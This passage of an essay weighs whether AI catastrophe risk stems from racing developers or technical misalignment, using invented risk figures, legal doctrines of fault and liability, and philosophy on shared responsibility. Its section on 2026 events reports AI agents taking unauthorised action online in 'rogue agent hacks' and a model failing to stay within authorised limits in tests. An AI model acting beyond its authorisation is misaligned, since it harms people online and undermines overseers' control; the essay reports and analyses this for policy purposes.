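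However, those figures rest on the assumption that patient developers still release their systems after six months, even when alignment is hard. Krueger thinks people could agree never to build such systems at all. Suppose that, in a world with better incentives, such an agreement lowered the risk in the hard case from 80 percent to 10 percent. With the middle weights, the total risk would fall from 30.8 percent to 3.6 percent, so 88 percent of it would depend on incentives. That share would rise from 18 percent to 89 percent for the pessimist, and from 59 percent to 85 percent for the optimist.

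Whether most of the risk is structural therefore depends heavily on how much we think people's incentives could improve. Someone who thinks a lasting ban is feasible has good reason to agree with Krueger, however hard alignment is, while someone who expects at most a short delay has less reason to. Neither view implies that technical work is unimportant. If alignment were certain to be easy, the racing developers' risk would fall from 30.8 percent to 2 percent, so by the same reasoning 94 percent of it is technical.

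Krueger's claim is also about more than racing. He expects people to deploy AI recklessly by default, as they would any technology whose harms fall on others, because most are willing to accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. A company with no rivals could do the same, so an estimate of how much risk depends on racing would miss that part of his claim.

### Comparing interventions

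The rankings are more useful if we rank specific interventions by how much each would change the total risk. This does not require deciding whether to attribute a catastrophe to race dynamics or to technical alignment failure.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that some techniques for aligning AI systems probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably does what its operators want is also more useful to operators with terrible aims. They look for "uniform improvements", which lower the risk of either AI takeover or catastrophic misuse without raising the other risk. Reducing race dynamics is one of their main candidates, since it would give developers and regulators more time to deal with both dangers. They are less sure about publishing the weights of powerful models, which makes misuse easier but also helps independent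 safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands.

Suppose the total risk is again 48 percent, and a foundation can fund only one of three projects. The first would try to arrange a joint delay between companies A and B. The second would try to shorten the alignment method enough that both companies would use it despite the race. If either project succeeded, it would remove 27 points of misalignment risk but add 3 points of misuse risk, because the systems would be easier to control. The delay would also remove 5 points by giving the companies time to improve security. The third project would screen users more carefully and remove 6 points of misuse risk.

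| Project | Reduction if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint delay | 29 points | 10% | 2.9 points |
| Shorter alignment method | 24 points | 20% | 4.8 points |
| Screening of users | 6 points | 90% | 5.4 points |

With these invented figures, the foundation should pay for screening, even though neither analyst ranked misuse as the largest category. If diplomats thought a joint delay had a 30 percent chance of success, its expected reduction would rise to 8.7 points, making it the best choice. Reclassifying the catastrophe as structural would not change any figure in the table.

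The foundation would have to recalculate after each success. Once A and B had agreed to wait, only 3 points of misalignment risk would remain, so a shorter method could no longer remove 27. The shorter method might still be worth funding, because companies are more likely to keep a promise to wait two months than one to wait six.

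## Who is held responsible under each label

A funder can compare interventions without blaming anyone, but survivors, courts and legislators would want to know who was responsible for the catastrophe. People disagree about which label would help the developers escape blame.

### "Accident" and "structural" as excuses

Krueger thinks that calling harm from misaligned AI an "accident", as many people do, absolves those who researched, built and released the system. In his view they should have known better, and some almost certainly did. Neither good intentions nor a failure to predict exactly how things went wrong would excuse them.

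Rohin Shah replied that the words suggest the opposite when a product causes harm. After an accident, people ask why the company didn't deal with the problem, as they asked Boeing about the 737 MAX. "Structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that people who heard "accident" would conclude that developers just had to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that make developers less careful.

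Other commenters also disagreed about what "accident" implies. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter said that people in road safety are giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse.

"Responsible" can mean that someone caused a harm, was at fault for it, or had a duty to prevent it. A patient developer that applies the alignment method properly could still, through bad luck, cause a catastrophe without being at fault. If companies A and B take the same gamble and only A's system escapes, their managers are equally at fault, although A's system did the damage. A regulator with the power to make both companies wait had a duty to use it, even though it built neither system.

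Neither label tells us whether the managers' choice was excusable. For that we need to know what they knew.

### Five levels of fault

A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed five levels of fault that lawyers distinguish, and Krueger's post includes a similar list on a slide adapted from one by Henry Ashton. The right-hand column applies these levels to the example case.

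| Level | State of mind | What it would mean for A's managers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm | They release the system to cause a catastrophe |
| Oblique intent | Does not want the harm but knows it will follow | Their engineers have told them that the system is virtually certain to escape |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a chance of harm | They know about the 30 percent risk |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | They never ask what skipping the method might do |
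| Blameless accident | Could not have been expected to know | Nobody has any reason to suspect such systems |

A's managers knew about the risk, so they were at least close to reckless. Criminal law usually also requires the risk to be unjustified. A surgeon who performs an operation that kills 30 percent of patients is not reckless if the patient would certainly die without it. A's managers might argue that B's plans put them in a similar situation. But the surgeon's patient agreed to the operation and hoped to gain from it, whereas A exposed billions of people to a risk without asking them, largely to protect its own position.

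Rob Bensinger warned against calling the danger "recklessness". A machine-learning researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work might decide that the word applied to someone else. He also thought it would draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI. These are good reasons not to use the word for a category of risk. They matter less when we judge a decision afterwards, because legal recklessness depends on what people knew and did, and a manager who worried about the 30 percent for weeks could still be reckless.

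The levels apply to individual people, so one catastrophe can involve several levels. The managers may have been reckless, the board negligent because it never asked about alignment, and a junior engineer blameless because nobody told her that the company had dropped the method. Either label is compatible with these judgments. Competition might reduce the managers' blame a little, as temptation sometimes does, but it did not make them less aware of the risk.

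### "A rival would have done it anyway"

The managers' best defence is that waiting would have been pointless.

1. If A had not released its unaligned system, B would have released one just as dangerous.
2. A's release therefore made no difference to whether there was a catastrophe.
3. An act that makes no difference to the outcome is not wrong.
4. A's release was therefore not wrong.

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines this kind of argument. Its main example is a scientist who agrees to develop chemical weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better to drop the research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer could give the same excuse, since somebody else will usually want the money. Most of us would not take the excuse seriously from a killer, but it is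 surprisingly hard to refute.

Premise 1 is a claim about B, so A's managers need evidence for it, since B might have waited if A had. B's managers can make the same claim about A. In a race with thirty developers, all thirty could say that somebody else would have gone ahead, and nobody would be to blame for a danger they all created.

Premise 2 doesn't follow unless B was certain to ship and a second release would have added nothing. With the figures used earlier, A's restraint still lowers the risk by 2.7 percentage points, or by more if the two systems fail independently. That would be a lot for one company's decision to add to the risk of a catastrophe, and it looks small only because the total is 30. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's paper, calls this a "size illusion". People who see that a donation won't end a famine come to think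 it won't make a significant difference to anyone, though it may save a life.

With many developers, each company's contribution might be too small to notice. Glover has another story about this, in which a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Every bowl held a hundred beans, so the villagers again go without lunch, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, we should count each person's contribution as a fraction of the total, however small, and not as zero. If thirty similar developers together added 27 points of risk, each would have added 0.9 points.

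This division is less arbitrary than dividing the risk between the race and the difficulty of alignment, because the thirty releases are the same kind of thing. But Glover's principle does not cover cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where a vote that doesn't affect who wins contributes nothing to the result. Similarly, if all thirty systems had the same flaw and would fail together, the twenty-ninth release would add nothing to the risk.

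### What else a refusal changes

Glover's main reply to premise 2 is that a refusal has side effects. The scientist who turns down the weapons job can do something more useful, which the person who takes it may never have wanted to do. Refusing on principle can also make such work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist criticise the research without looking like a hypocrite.

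Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A small party that wins more votes looks more electable, which brings it more votes at the next election. In the example, suppose that A's public decision to wait raised the chance that B waits from 10 to 30 percent. The risk would then be

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 3% = 21.9%

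A's restraint would lower the risk by 8.1 points, three times as much as before.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to start a spiral of this kind, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that some candidates name the practice only to fit in. His larger objection is that a leading company also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

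Amodei also makes a stronger argument than "a rival would have done it anyway". He thinks a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on an earlier Amodei essay, Zvi complains that Amodei flatly states that others will go ahead regardless. That belief supports building AI only if its builder is more careful than the others. A's managers cannot use the stronger argument, because they skipped the same precaution B did.

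### Acts that make no difference

But if B was certain to ship, the two systems would have failed together, and nobody would have noticed A's refusal, then Glover would have to accept the conclusion, because he accepts premise 3. He admits that side effects don't always give a reason to refuse. His scientist, for example, might have no influence, a large family to feed and no prospect of other work.

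Glover considers one way to resist, from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which said that lies might enter the world and even dominate it, but not through him. On this principle, A's managers should refuse to release the system, whatever B does. Glover suspects that people who follow it keep their hands clean at someone else's expense. He compares them to a sinner in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion. She kicks away the others who cling to her, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

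Still, Glover separates judging an act from judging a person. We can admire someone for refusing to take part in something terrible even if refusing achieved nothing. Similarly, we can fault A's managers even though their release did no extra harm, because they did not know it would make no difference, and a willingness to gamble with other people's lives is a bad trait.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more direct reason to reject premise 3. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, so if premise 3 were true, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

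Parfit limited the responsible group to the smallest one whose members could together have prevented the harm by acting differently. In the example, that group is A and B, which could have removed most of the risk if both had waited. A third company with no system near release would not belong to the group, even if it had also neglected alignment. By Parfit's argument, A and B are to blame for a race between them even if neither could have stopped it alone. This seems right to me when the harm is overdetermined.

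### Common practice in the courts

A's lawyers might argue instead that A was no worse than anyone else in the industry. American courts have long held that this doesn't rule out negligence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a case about tugboats, a federal appeals court held that a company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice.

In March 1928, two tugs left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three barges. A gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and two barges sank with their coal. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed the weather warnings that should have sent them to shelter. Judge Learned Hand wrote the federal appeals court's opinion in the case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Few tug companies supplied receivers at the time, so the tugs' owner could fairly say it had followed normal practice.

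Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, held the owner liable anyway. He explained that common practice is usually reasonable, but a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. Courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Competition can cause an industry to lag in this way, so A and B could not defend themselves merely by showing that every developer skipped the method.

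The comparison isn't perfect, because a radio receiver was cheap and A's method takes six months. In a later case, in 1947, Hand suggested that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the catastrophe would do 10 trillion dollars' worth of damage. Even if A's delay lowered the risk by only 2.7 points, it would be worth 270 billion dollars, so A would be careless to skip the method unless waiting cost more than that. (These figures are invented, and a court might have trouble estimating either side.)

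In his November essay, Amodei argued that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

### When several parties share the liability

The barges in *The T. J. Hooper* were in poor condition too. One leaked and its steam pump failed, and coal blocked the other's pumps. The trial judge held each tug and barge jointly liable to the owner of the lost cargo, and made each tug pay half the damages for its barge. The cargo owner did not have to prove how much of the loss came from the missing radio and how much from the pumps.

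Under joint liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any of the responsible parties, who can then dispute how to divide it among themselves. Many American states now limit this rule and, at least in some cases, make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Amodei also says in his essay that responsibility should be assigned according to fault.

Whether companies are jointly liable or liable only for their own shares matters when one of them can't pay. Suppose A and B release unaligned systems that together do 100 billion dollars of damage, and a court finds A 60 percent at fault and B 40 percent. A has only 20 billion left. If each company pays only its share, the victims get 20 billion from A and 40 billion from B. Under joint liability, B has to cover what A can't, so the victims get the full 100 billion. Joint liability therefore gives each developer a financial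 reason to care whether its rival is careful.

If only A's system escaped, B would probably owe the victims nothing, because competing with A is not a legal wrong, even if it frightened A's managers. If both systems escaped and nobody could tell which one did the damage, the victims would have a better claim against B. In a 1948 California case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it, but the state's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless that hunter could show that the pellet wasn't his.

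### Responsibility for the race

Courts can rule on A's release, and sometimes on B's, but no one can bring a lawsuit against the race itself. Many people contributed to it without breaking the law. Investors rewarded speed, suppliers sold chips to both companies, and customers switched to whichever model was newer.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it can be hard to find one who is responsible for it. AI companies have the problem as well. At OpenAI, for example, some staff noticed things before the Hugging Face attack that did not reach the leaders who handled a later warning. An inquiry into who knew enough to be reckless might find that no single person did. One answer is to hold the company responsible for what its staff knew collectively, and another is to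 blame whoever designed an organisation in which warnings could get lost.

Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice goes further. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford near her job. Her landlord, the estate agents and the other tenants all follow the rules and mostly treat her decently, but she may end up homeless. Young thinks that everyone whose ordinary actions help produce this situation shares a responsibility to change it. She distinguishes this responsibility, which concerns what people should do next, from guilt. People can usually meet it only by acting together.

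Young says how much each person has to do depends on how much power they have over the situation, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how easily they can organise. In the example case, a large investor in both companies has a lot of power and benefits from the race. A's engineers have less power individually but can organise, because their managers need them. A customer who pays for a chatbot has very little of either.

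Under Young's theory of structural responsibility, the best known of its kind, calling the catastrophe structural gives more people a responsibility to act. It doesn't excuse A's managers, because Young keeps ordinary liability for people who do wrong, and the managers, unlike Sandy's landlord, took a 30 percent gamble with people's lives. Shah is still right that "structural" can sound like an excuse.

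A serious objection is that when everyone shares a responsibility, no one has a definite duty to act. An investor can agree that the race is dangerous and wait for other investors to act without breaking any obligation. Martha Nussbaum raised a related problem in her foreword to Young's book. If people are not to blame for ignoring their responsibility this year, they can ignore it next year too and never become guilty of anything. The objection seems right to me unless someone turns the shared responsibility into specific duties. For example, if the regulator must inspect both companies before either starts a new training run, we know whom to blame when the inspection doesn't happen.

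### What developers did in 2026

How much blame A's managers deserve also depends on whether a developer under pressure can realistically wait. The events of 2026 provide some evidence.

In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what A's managers thought, except that Anthropic published it. A rule like this is understandable for one company, but if two evenly matched companies both adopt it, neither will pause.

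Companies did pause after things went wrong. OpenAI halted some of its training in August, after the Hugging Face attack. Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, after its agents had also taken unauthorised action online. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

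Meanwhile, some people were asking for a slowdown that did not depend on accidents. In an open letter, AI company employees called for preparations to slow the most advanced development if necessary. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed over when slowing down would be prudent. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls building AI too fast "reckless" and proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The other two needed rivals or governments to take part.

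OpenAI matched the first commitment, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. But Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership saw the proposal as a Cold War tactic. The developers, like A and B, were therefore asking for a joint delay that they couldn't arrange without help.

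Anthropic took a further step alone on 30 November by putting off pre-training its next model until at least January, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay was at least six weeks, no safety incident had prompted it, and dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic would make up some of the lost time. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people.

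Anthropic began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. This is the news agency's interpretation, but it is plausible.

These events make it harder for a developer to say that it had no choice. Anthropic could give up six weeks while OpenAI was still competing with it, less than two weeks after going public and raising 81.3 billion dollars. But six weeks is under a quarter of the time A needed, and a short delay at the start of training may be easier for a company to accept than a long one just before release. The evidence supports blaming a developer that refuses to wait a few weeks, but it leaves more room for sympathy with one that would have to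 wait six months alone.

Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi replied that he saw no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out. The promise wouldn't help in the example case, because A's managers believe that AI can be built safely and know how to do it, but don't want to take the time.

### Duties before the harm

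Recent laws mostly place their duties on individual developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks. None of these laws requires one developer to wait for another or makes anyone responsible for slowing the race between them. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

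Amodei's proposals for federal law would go further, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves and a general duty to pace development. Applying the same rule to every company would protect a careful company from a careless rival. It would also make responsibility clearer, because a company that broke the rule could not say that its competitors had left it no alternative.

Laws that apply before a catastrophe matter more here than they do for tugboats, because afterwards there may be nobody to sue and no court to sue in. Suppose a release has a 30 percent chance of doing 50 trillion dollars of damage, so the expected harm is 15 trillion. The company is worth 1 trillion and can't pay more than that. If there is only a 20 percent chance that courts still work after the catastrophe, the company's expected liability is

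30% × 20% × 1 trillion = 60 billion dollars

This is 1/250 of the expected harm. A company that cared only about money would release the system for any profit above 60 billion, and it would owe nothing if everyone died.

Governments can narrow the gap by penalising the gamble itself, for example with a fine for skipping the alignment method. The fine would apply to both A and B, regardless of whose system escaped, but it would have to be large. SB 53's maximum of 1 million dollars per violation would not change A's plans. Another approach, suggested by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is for courts to award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk in advance, since after a catastrophe it might be unable to pay and there might be no courts to order it to.

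Someone also has to check that developers keep their promises. Evaluators inside the companies could do this, but Zvi says the labs are not giving them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If the evaluators find that A has skipped the method, they need to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to stop the release. A government that saw the danger only as misalignment might give an official that power over each company separately, and each company would then tell the official that the other was about to ship. It would be better to let the same official stop both together.
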